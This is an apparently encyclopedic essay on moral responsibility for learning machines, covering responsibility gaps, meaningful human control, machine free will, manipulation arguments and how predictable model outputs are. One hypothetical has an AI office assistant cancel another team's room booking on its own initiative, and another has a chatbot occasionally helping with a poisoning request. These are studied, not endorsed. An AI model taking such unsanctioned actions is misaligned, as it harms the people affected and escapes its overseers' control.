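This reply denies that a maker has to foresee the particular act. She may only need to foresee how often such acts will happen. Suppose that a company's medical chatbot gives harmful advice once in 10,000 uses, and that people will use it ten million times next year. The expected number of harms is

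10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000.

If the errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that the actual number will be between 940 and 1,060. The company can therefore foresee the total to within about 6%, but it can't foresee which uses will cause harm. For each use, the best prediction is that nothing will go wrong. Always predicting this would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every harm.

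Someone who asks the chatbot twenty questions has only about a 0.2% chance of getting harmful advice, so she can reasonably expect to get none. The company, however, can be practically certain that many of its users will get harmful advice.

Matthias rejected statistical prediction in a footnote. He wrote that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". That seems right if the question is who chose a particular error, but people can be negligent without knowing whom they will hurt. A builder who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is negligent even if he can't say which passer-by they will hit. In another footnote, Matthias allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but called this "a different point". For many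 victims it may be the main point, and a warning won't always be enough, because some victims, like the child injured by the robot dog, haven't read the manual.

Foreseeing 1,000 harms doesn't by itself make the company negligent. If the same people would have received harmful advice 3,000 times from other sources, releasing the chatbot prevents 2,000 harms. The company could still be negligent if it had skipped another month of cheap training that would have halved the error rate. It would then be to blame for about 500 avoidable harms, even though the release did more good than harm overall.

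It is harder to say what the company is to blame for in a single case. Suppose Anna is one of the 1,000. If retraining the chatbot would have halved its errors, there is roughly a 50% chance that it would have spared her. The company's carelessness harmed about 500 people, but it may be impossible to find out whether Anna was one of them. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution, it might not be to blame for what happened to any of the remaining 500, even though it knew there would be about that many. Whether it should compensate them anyway is a question for liability law.

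All this assumes that the company knows the rate. If it tests the chatbot 30,000 times without a harmful answer, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but only if the tests resemble real use. Matthias's argument is stronger for machines that keep learning, since the rate measured in the factory may be wrong a month later. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, concentrates on harms nobody foresaw, but some of those harms could have been foreseen. If the makers don't know how often a machine will hurt people, that may be a reason not to release it yet, and they can't easily use that ignorance as an excuse afterwards.

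Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, consider whether merely exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot could count as criminal negligence. They think treating it that way might be reasonable when such robots first appear on the market, but doubt it is a good long-term solution. They prefer strict licensing and compensation to punishing people just for selling robots that learn, because overly strict standards of care would hold back useful machines.

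### Meaningful human control

Other philosophers deny that control requires a person to predict or direct each act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account on a compatibilist theory by John Fischer and Martin Ravizza, whose work also inspired Matthias's notion of control. On this theory, a person has the control she needs for responsibility if the process behind her decision responds to reasons and is her own. For example, a man with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to go into the street to help someone but find it extremely difficult, because his decisions don't respond well enough to the reason he recognises.

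Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and they set two conditions for meaningful human control:

1. **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. **Tracing:** at least one person who helps to design or use the system is able to understand what it can do, and also that others may legitimately blame her for its effects.

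A good record isn't enough for tracking. In one of their examples, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and appears to do it perfectly, but it relies on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore call a husky in the snow a wolf. To track the animals, it would have to give the right answer even if the background were different. Similarly, a weapon that tracks the presence of children must detect them if they are at the target and not report them if they aren't.

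Drunk driving is a familiar example of tracing. By the time of the crash, the driver may be unable to control his car, but we blame him because he chose to drink earlier. With machines, responsibility can trace back to someone other than the operator. A pilot should check before take-off that her aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let her do what she ought to do. If she had no way of discovering a flaw in it, the responsibility may lie with the engineers or inspectors.

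On this account, a person can control a machine without being present when it acts, and someone who is present can lack control, for example if her only job is to press a button whenever a light goes on. Designers can improve control by changing the machine's surroundings as well as the machine. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

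Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that gaps can occur. In one of their cases, a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. No single person both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it, so the tracing condition fails. One might reply that whoever sent the commanders into battle without proper training is to blame. If so, someone can be to blame even when no one has meaningful control.

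The account fits trained models much better than a requirement to predict every output does, but how it applies to a single output is less clear. Suppose a chatbot refuses 9,999 out of 10,000 requests for help with poisoning someone and answers the other one. It generally responds well to its makers' reasons, but it failed to do so in the one case that matters. A defender could say that people who usually respond to reasons are also responsible for their occasional lapses. That is plausible for a person's own lapses, but it takes a further argument to show that a maker is responsible for her machine's lapses too. The strongest argument is probably that she knew the machine would sometimes lapse.

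In 2018 the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed treating machines as participants in collaborations that people lead. A car company that monitors its self-driving cars and updates their software is then rather like a manager, who answers for her team's work without dictating every decision. On this view, people remain responsible after the machine starts making decisions. The proposal works best where somebody is actually supervising. Matthias's cancer program was meant for places with no expert to check it, and Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that some AI cases, unlike the military ones, have nobody whose role makes them responsible.

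### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers, including Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, reject the idea of a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents*, as they did in 2023, that the concept is contradictory. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. They conclude that it must be possible to assign the blame, so there is no gap.

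This argument depends heavily on the word "fitting". Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the makers, so he needn't say that blaming them is fitting. He can say instead that people are used to finding someone responsible for certain harms, but will often find no one when a learning machine causes them. Having a reason to do something also may not imply being able to do it. For example, someone may feel she has a reason to apologise to a friend who has died.

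Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people believe in gaps. One explanation is that people forget that a terrible event can be an accident. If the sun dazzles a sober and careful driver and she hits someone, she isn't to blame, but that doesn't create a gap, because the crash was an accident. Another is that people look only at whoever was directly involved. A self-driving car has no driver, but it has what they call "enablers", such as engineers, manufacturers and regulators, and a crash may be due to their negligence.

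They also object to using human beings as the standard. Sparrow supports his case by pointing out that a human pilot would face charges, and Johannes Himmelreich, whom they quote, builds a similar comparison into his definition of a gap. If the machine isn't a moral agent, they say, we should compare it with a young child, and we don't think anything is wrong when nobody blames a young child. Sparrow's example of child soldiers complicates this a little, because most people want someone to answer for the killings. But they probably want to blame the adults who gave the children guns, which supports the point about enablers.

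Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a "control gap". An agent has one if it has less control than the moral control it should have or, in a machine's case, imitate. They measure the shortfall by risk, and the acceptable level may be lower for machines than for people. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone. The medical chatbot would have one if an error rate of 1 in 10,000 were unacceptable, even before anyone had followed its advice. The makers and regulators have a duty to close the gap, and may be to blame for the resulting harm if they don't. This view shifts attention to what people can do in advance, but it requires someone to decide which risks are acceptable.

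*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Not knowing who is to blame is different from lacking control. If a careless engineer causes a crash and the records that would identify him are lost, someone is responsible even though nobody can find out who.

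Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. They connect the dispute to older questions about responsibility, such as whether being responsible depends on our practices of holding one another responsible, as some philosophers think. If it does, a society might close a responsibility gap by agreeing that companies will answer for whatever their machines do. If responsibility is instead a fact that our practices have to respect, such an agreement might provide compensation without making anyone blameworthy.

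Some responsibility gaps may also be good. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) considers choices in which every option involves a serious wrong or loss. It argues that people who make such choices have to live with them, and that handing the choices to autonomous machines can reduce this burden, provided people accept that some responsibility gaps are virtuous. For example, a hospital might spare a doctor years of guilt by letting a machine decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator. But someone at the hospital would still have to choose the machine and approve its criteria, and that person might feel guilty too.

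## The view that a programmed system can control its own actions

According to Matthias, when the maker of a learning machine loses control of it, that control passes to the machine's users and surroundings. Some philosophers think the machine itself can have some of that control. They hold that a programmed system could choose between courses of action and control which one it takes, even if its program determines every step. If they are right, proving that an output follows from a program doesn't prove that the programmer controls the output.

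### Dennett on being caused and being controlled

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett argued that people fear determinism partly because they confuse being caused with being controlled. On his account, A controls B only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A controller must therefore have desires and a way to act on them. A woman flying a model aeroplane by radio controls it because she can make it climb, turn or dive as she likes. The wind can also make it dive, but the wind doesn't want anything, so it doesn't control the aeroplane.

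Dennett used the example of a spacecraft to explain how designers can hand over control. Engineers can steer the craft by radio while it is near the Earth, but once it is far away, their signals arrive too late to help in an emergency. They therefore build it to monitor its position and correct its own course. Everything it does still has causes that go back to the engineers, who chose its equipment and aims, but at that distance only the craft can choose between manoeuvres as the need arises.

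He said the same about the past. Events before our birth may have caused everything we do, but they don't control us, because they had no wishes about us and no way of finding out what we were doing.

Much later, Dennett (2019) illustrated the same difference with ballistic trajectories in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight, but once it has left her hand she can do nothing about a gust of wind. A drone pilot can correct for the gust because she gets feedback from the drone, and Dennett pointed out that all her control depends on this feedback. A programmer can specify every rule a system follows without having this kind of control, which is closest to steering. If she sells a chess program she wrote entirely by hand, she still can't make a customer's copy lose tomorrow's game.

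In the same lecture, Dennett accepted the writer Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, and added that anyone who loves his strings will protect them from people who want to turn him into a puppet. By this standard, a chatbot that any user can talk into anything has little control over itself, and it would have more if it could recognise and resist such attempts.

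Dennett thought that autonomy, or self-control, comes in many forms. In the abstract of *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett (2018) credited bacteria, oak trees and ants with a simple form, which requires sensitivity to their surroundings but nothing like consciousness, "unless we want to call automatic elevators conscious". In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a draft about the murderous computer in the film *2001*, Dennett (1996) set a higher standard for moral responsibility, which he wrote requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue showed little sign of these. It avoided searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had built in that policy, and it had no flexible control over it.

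Dennett thought that ordinary adults have the control that responsibility requires. The philosopher Gregg Caruso holds that factors beyond our control ultimately made us what we are. In an exchange quoted in Philosophics' *Moral Responsibility* (2022), Dennett replied to him that some people can't control themselves, that most can in all but extreme circumstances, and that this difference is obvious once one separates control from causation.

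### List's three conditions

List developed Dennett's approach into a checklist that one can apply to people, animals and machines. Something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency:** it can act towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
3. **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and similar states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

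Dennett did not always require the second condition. He gave the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. We still regard Luther as having acted freely. List thinks Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether our best explanations of its behaviour have to describe it as an agent making choices. Dennett holds that anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is an agent by definition. List takes the success of such explanations only as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

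Critics may object that a language model has no beliefs to act on, since it can give different answers to different users and perhaps only produces words that fit the statistics of its training text. List answers with an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that accurate beliefs can be useful for predicting words. A model continuing a set of directions from Prague to Toronto will do better if something inside it works like a map. Whether models have such states is then largely a question for experiments. List cites one in which Gurnee and Tegmark found individual artificial neurons that reliably encoded places and times.

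List argues that when we explain something as an agent, we already assume that it has alternatives. For example, an investigator may ask why a self-driving car drove on at a junction rather than stopping. Anyone who answers by citing the car's goals and information is assuming that it could have stopped.

The third condition depends on what counts as making a difference. When List raises his arm to vote in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" is the difference-making cause if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in other similar circumstances.

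The same test applies to a travel program that books Maria a train because its goal is to find the cheapest journey. If its goal had been to find the fastest journey, it would have booked a flight. With the same goal on a similar day, it would have booked the train again. So the goal made the difference, but the exact pattern of numbers inside the program did not. If Maria had added "please" to her request, the numbers would have been slightly different and the program would still have booked the train. The numbers implement the goal, but they are too detailed to explain the booking well.

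If the developer gave the program its goal, her decision also made a difference to the booking. A system can therefore have causal control over an action, in List's sense, while its maker also has some control over that action.

### How a determined system can have alternatives

The second condition looks hard for a computer to meet. If a deterministic algorithm fixes what the system does next, the system never seems to have more than one possible action. List replies that a system can be deterministic when described in fine detail and indeterministic when described more broadly.

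A simple robot illustrates the point. It has four detailed internal states, or microstates, numbered 1 to 4. An observer who knows nothing about the microstates can see only whether the robot is waiting or going.

| Microstate now | What the robot is doing | Next microstate | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting | 2 | Waits |
| 2 | Waiting | 3 | Goes |
| 3 | Going | 4 | Goes |
| 4 | Going | 1 | Waits |

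Each microstate has exactly one successor, so the lower level is deterministic. The upper level is not, because a robot described only as waiting could either wait again, if it is in microstate 1, or go, if it is in microstate 2. List argues that when we ask what an agent could have done, we mean what was possible given its state as an agent, which includes its beliefs and goals but not every detail of its hardware.

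List's view may seem to mistake the observer's ignorance for freedom. He would answer that beliefs, goals and options exist only at the upper level, so someone who looks up the microstate is no longer talking about choices. He thinks that if the best explanation of the system needs the upper level, we should accept the alternatives at that level as real.

The robot is too simple to fully support List's argument, because an observer who remembers what it was doing a moment ago can remove the uncertainty about what it will do next. If it was going and is now waiting, it must be in microstate 1 and will wait again. List's argument requires a system whose upper-level history doesn't determine what it does next. Large networks may meet this requirement, because billions of numbers could realise the same beliefs and goals in an enormous number of ways.

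The argument also applies to a die. Its exact motion may determine how it lands, but the description "someone threw a fair die" leaves six results possible. List accepts that the point about levels holds for many kinds of systems, so he also requires agency and causal control.

The fact that an algorithm is deterministic doesn't by itself imply that the system has no alternatives. Someone who believes that free will needs a genuinely open future will still object that a robot in microstate 1 was never going to go, but this weaker conclusion stands without her agreement.

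Nearly 60% of the philosophers in a survey that List cites call themselves compatibilists, so most of those surveyed would not see a deterministic algorithm as an obstacle to a system controlling its own actions.

### Why randomness and unpredictability are poor tests

If determinism doesn't rule out free will, a machine shouldn't need randomness to have it. If a chatbot drew its random numbers from a detector of radioactive decay, its program and input would no longer determine its words, but it would have no more control over them than before.

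List also rejects unpredictability as a test. His friends can predict that he will always order a soft drink at restaurants because they know he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses the drink. Dennett agreed that the kind of free will worth wanting doesn't require absolute unpredictability. He thought people who want such unpredictability have exaggerated a sensible wish to keep their thinking private from those who might exploit it.

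This is a problem for anyone who calls a system weak because its maker can predict its output. A chatbot that refuses every request for help with a poisoning is predictable, and so is a decent pharmacist. The maker may predict the chatbot's refusal from its goals, just as the pharmacist's colleagues predict hers from her values.

### Chess computers, prompted chatbots and Martela's agents

List doesn't attribute free will to a chess computer, though it might seem to meet his conditions because it considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best against its objective. He points out that one can also describe the computer as a device with a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to the next, without mentioning goals or options. He would attribute free will only where treating the system as an agent gives a clearly better explanation, and he thinks it doesn't for a chess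 computer or a thermostat.

This works well for the thermostat but is less convincing for the chess computer, because nobody could write out its rule position by position. The practical way to state the rule is that the machine picks the move with the highest score, which reintroduces the goal. List concedes in a note that one might argue this. He could instead say that the chess computer has a very small amount of free will, since he allows that free will may come in degrees.

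Many chatbots do nothing until someone gives them a prompt, and Nyholm has argued that such machines don't act on their own. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. His claim that a system has free will covers only the periods when it is making choices. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Someone can start a system without controlling everything it does afterward, just as an employee who works only on tasks her manager sets may still decide how to do them.

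List doesn't say whether any current system has free will, but Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychologist, has studied the question. Neuroscience News reports that his 2025 study found that two generative AI agents met all three conditions. His test, as quoted in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, is whether an observer trying to understand a system's behaviour "must assume that it makes free choices". Martela calls this "functional" free will, as distinct from "physical" free will. List avoids this distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind, whereas he thinks free will doesn't belong to the physical level at all.

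According to the report on Martela's study, such autonomy may also move moral accountability from developers to AI agents. This doesn't follow on List's account, because he uses "free will" to describe and explain behaviour, while moral responsibility is about what someone deserves or owes and also requires the capacity for moral thought. A chimpanzee, for example, may choose and control its actions without being morally responsible for them.

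List also separates free will, which involves choosing and controlling one's actions, from consciousness, which means having experiences. The two occur together in people, but he sees no conceptual reason why either must require the other.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects this separation. It accepts List's conditions as necessary but holds that a system meeting them has only "functional autonomy". It argues that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment, which current AI systems lack. The requirement about goals seems reasonable, and researchers could study it by checking whether a system ever rejects a goal it started with. It is less obvious that only a conscious being could revise its goals in this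 way.

### The manipulation arguments

A machine might meet all of List's conditions and still act on goals that someone else gave it. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about people. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the usual argument:

1. A person whom someone has manipulated into an action is neither free nor responsible in performing it.
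2. In a deterministic world, there is no relevant difference between her and an ordinary person.
3. Therefore, in a deterministic world, ordinary people are neither free nor responsible.

The argument is aimed at compatibilists. Its first premise also bears directly on machines, because people design them to act in certain ways.

Derk Pereboom supports both premises with four cases, each of which ends with Professor Plum killing Ms White for selfish reasons:

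1. Neuroscientists created Plum and produce each of his mental states by a kind of radio control, including the reasoning that leads to the murder.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they can't control him directly.
3. Plum's home and community trained him to be equally selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where physical causes determine everything, and he is just as selfish.

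In every case, Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He doesn't act on an irresistible desire, he approves of the desire he acts on, and he can respond to reasons, including moral ones. Pereboom expects us to say that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision each time.

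Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one designer and one act. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, and from these she works out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She creates the zygote, and 30 years later Ernie does what she planned. The argument runs:

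1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and not morally responsible for anything.
2. Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from a normal person in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible.

Mele has not taken a side. Ernie resembles a programmed machine more closely than Plum does in the first case, because Diana finishes her work before he exists and never interferes afterward. In Dennett's terms, she is like someone who throws a stone, except that her perfect knowledge makes feedback unnecessary.

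### Replies by McKenna and by Fischer and Ravizza

In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2014) attacks the first premise, an approach he calls a hard-line reply. He thinks attacking the second is risky because an opponent can usually change the story to give the manipulated person whatever seemed to be missing.

McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. In the fourth case, Plum is a psychologically normal adult who can feel guilt, pride and resentment. The two sides disagree about whether he is responsible, so an open-minded person should begin undecided. If no case differs from the next in a relevant way, she should also be undecided about the first. McKenna claims only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in that case.

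Pereboom answered that an undecided person can learn from a clearer example. If she finds it obvious that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, that should help her decide about the fourth. McKenna concedes that the first two cases carry some weight, but he thinks other cases count against them. He describes Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. She came to believe that people should live life to the full. She didn't choose this influence, yet most people would regard her as free and responsible when she acts on it. Pereboom admits that cases like Ann's count against his view.

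Ann's case is useful to McKenna, but he acknowledges that it differs from Plum's first two cases in that nobody caused Ann's misfortune in order to shape her character. If this is why we judge her differently, we can infer less from her case about whether Plum is responsible.

John Fischer and Martin Ravizza, whose theory underlies the idea of meaningful human control, have a different defence. De Marco and Cyr class their theory as a "bypassing" view, which holds that manipulation removes a person's responsibility when it gets around her capacities for controlling her mental life. Fischer has objected that the scientists in Pereboom's first case bypass Plum's agency altogether. If they do, Plum in that case differs from an ordinary person, and the second premise fails.

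The defence doesn't work for Ernie, because he had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she made the zygote, and he later developed them in the normal way. Fischer argues about Ernie much as McKenna does, starting from the ordinary person. Fischer has also suggested that our doubts about manipulated people are really doubts about their autonomy, which he doesn't think responsibility requires.

### When the maker neither intended nor foresaw the act

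Real developers know far less than Diana. Suppose a company trains an AI office assistant to be efficient, and the assistant meets List's three conditions. One day it cancels another team's booking to get a meeting room, which nobody at the company wanted or expected. If Ernie isn't responsible for what he does, whether the assistant is in the same position depends on why he isn't.

| Why Ernie isn't responsible | Does this apply to the assistant? | Does it apply to people in a deterministic world? |
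|---|---|---|
| Another agent planned his act | No | No |
| Causes beyond his control determined his act | Yes | Yes |
| He acts on values from outside that he can't give up | Yes, if it can't give up its goals | Perhaps, for some innate drives |

The explanation in the first row belongs to a group of views that De Marco and Cyr (2024) call manipulator-focused in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. On these views, being subject to another agent's will affects our freedom and responsibility. If one of them is right, the company's ignorance matters a great deal, because the assistant wasn't carrying out anyone's plan to cancel the booking.

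Cases without a manipulator count against this explanation. De Marco and Cyr describe one in which a strange electromagnetic storm changes the values of a kind woman called Natalie while she sleeps, and the next day she kills her neighbour. Many people would excuse her, although no manipulator intended the killing. Xiaofei Liu thinks that such cases nevertheless favour manipulator-focused views, while De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, argues that they give defenders of bypassing views no reason to switch.

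Perfect foresight doesn't seem essential to the manipulation arguments either. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that these arguments require a manipulator who can predict the act perfectly, and that even a being like Diana couldn't do so. De Marco and Cyr suggest adding a small chance that the victim will faint just before he decides. The manipulator can then no longer be certain of the result, but the victim seems no more responsible when he stays conscious and goes ahead. Their example covers a maker who is nearly certain of an act she wants, but not a company that never thought of the act.

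Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, defend the explanation in the third row and apply it directly to robots. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They still doubt that it would be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities. They rely on another example of Mele's, in which a dean has a philosopher, Beth, secretly brainwashed until she values work as much as her colleague Ann (not McKenna's Ann). The two now think alike, but only Ann is autonomous, since Beth's values were forced on her.

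Hakli and Mäkelä think that learning doesn't give the robot control over its actions. It may learn to behave in ways its designers can't predict, but it needs a goal before it can learn anything, such as a reward to maximise. The designers supply that goal and the robot can't get rid of it, so whatever it learns has a compelled source. Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of the compulsion needn't be an agent. That makes the company's lack of intention irrelevant, but, like Hew's condition, it may also imply that people lack control, since they can't get rid of hunger or a dislike of pain. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of determination matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. But if compulsion doesn't require an agent, they would need to say more about why engineering is closer to brainwashing.

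They also assume that the goal used in training becomes the trained system's goal, but it may not. Evolution favoured people who had many children, yet plenty of people want none. Similarly, a developer who rewards an assistant for efficiency may end up with one that values efficiency, approval, or something she has no name for.

A maker often intends a trait but not the act that results from it, a case that falls between Diana's complete plan and the company's complete surprise. The company wanted an efficient assistant, and the assistant's efficiency led to the cancelled booking. Pereboom's third case is similar, since a community can train a child to be selfish without wanting him to murder anyone. People often hold such a person responsible and also blame those who raised him. If the assistant were capable of moral thought, people could likewise hold it responsible and also blame the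 company.

The timing of the training may matter too. When developers first train a network, it has no values for them to override, so it is like Ernie. Once it can assess its own goals, further training could replace goals it would have endorsed, which is closer to what the dean did to Beth. Someone who holds a bypassing view could therefore think that the later training undermines the system's control over its actions more than the initial training does, even if the developers didn't foresee the results of either.

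## How much of a trained model's output its makers can determine, predict and explain

Matthias's argument and the manipulation arguments both depend on what a machine's makers could have known before it acted. Researchers can partly measure this for trained models. Their results differ between determination, prediction and explanation, and between a model's general performance and a single answer.

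### Why the same question can get different answers

Once developers have fixed a model's weights, the same text and seed should give the same answer every time. In practice, the answers vary even with sampling off.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test of whether a model gives the same answer each time it gets the same request. Researchers at the company switched sampling off and gave the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

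The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations a language model needs to produce text don't normally depend on which part of a graphics chip finishes first. Repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result. Many engineers had thought that the order of additions varied because chips do many at once and some happen to finish before others, but this isn't the main reason.

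The main reason is that the server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. To save time, the software adds numbers in a different order for small batches than for large ones, which can change the last digit of a result. If two words are almost tied for first place, that change can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

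The researchers rewrote these operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this method took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, while the ordinary software took 26.

Whether the output is determined therefore depends on what counts as the input. The full set of requests on the server determines the answer to each one, but a user knows only her own request.

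This variation is poor evidence that a machine is outside its programmer's control. It has nothing to do with learning, since a hand-written program that adds long lists of numbers on the same chips can vary in the same way. Developers can also remove it if they accept a slower service. Other people's requests can change the answer, much as a gust of wind can push Dennett's drone off course, but nobody is using those requests to control the answer.

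### Predicting how well a model will do

Developers can predict some things about a model before they train it, especially its loss. To measure loss, they run the model on text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gives each actual next token. They then take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss.

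Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text. A common one is

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody could predict text perfectly. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind estimated that for their models E was 1.69, A was 406.4, B was 410.7, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

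1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Doubling both the weights and the text gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.066 + 0.134, or about 1.89. A company can estimate how much this would improve a model before paying to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

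It is harder to predict how quickly loss will fall over the years. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on some of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. The lines met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the first line for another nine months would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, while the second line gives about 0.117.

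This doesn't show that scaling laws failed, because they relate loss to model size and data and contain no dates. gw, a poster on the forum LessWrong, argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that publicly known events explain most of the bend. OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining, and then two years of research produced results in a single model in about March 2026. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. If so, people inside the company had a better chance of predicting the acceleration than anyone who extended a line on a graph. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

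Even an accurate forecast of loss leaves out much of what a finished model can do. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's proposal for an AI speed limit") gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

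| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Judged by loss alone, GPT-4.5 should have been the best of the four models, but it came third. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

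### Abilities that nobody foresaw

Loss is an average over a great many tokens, so it doesn't tell developers which abilities a model will have. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists in *Perplexity and Intelligence* what the company's models could do at various levels:

- At a loss of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation.
- At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of reasoning written out step by step.
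- At about 0.76, an internal model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and one that always gave it 47% would have a loss of 0.76. Nobody could have predicted from this improvement that the better model would prove new theorems. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

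thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi also questions how much of the jump in mathematics was due to the lower loss, since everything about these models tends to improve at the same time. In that case the link between the two would be of little use for predicting the next ability.

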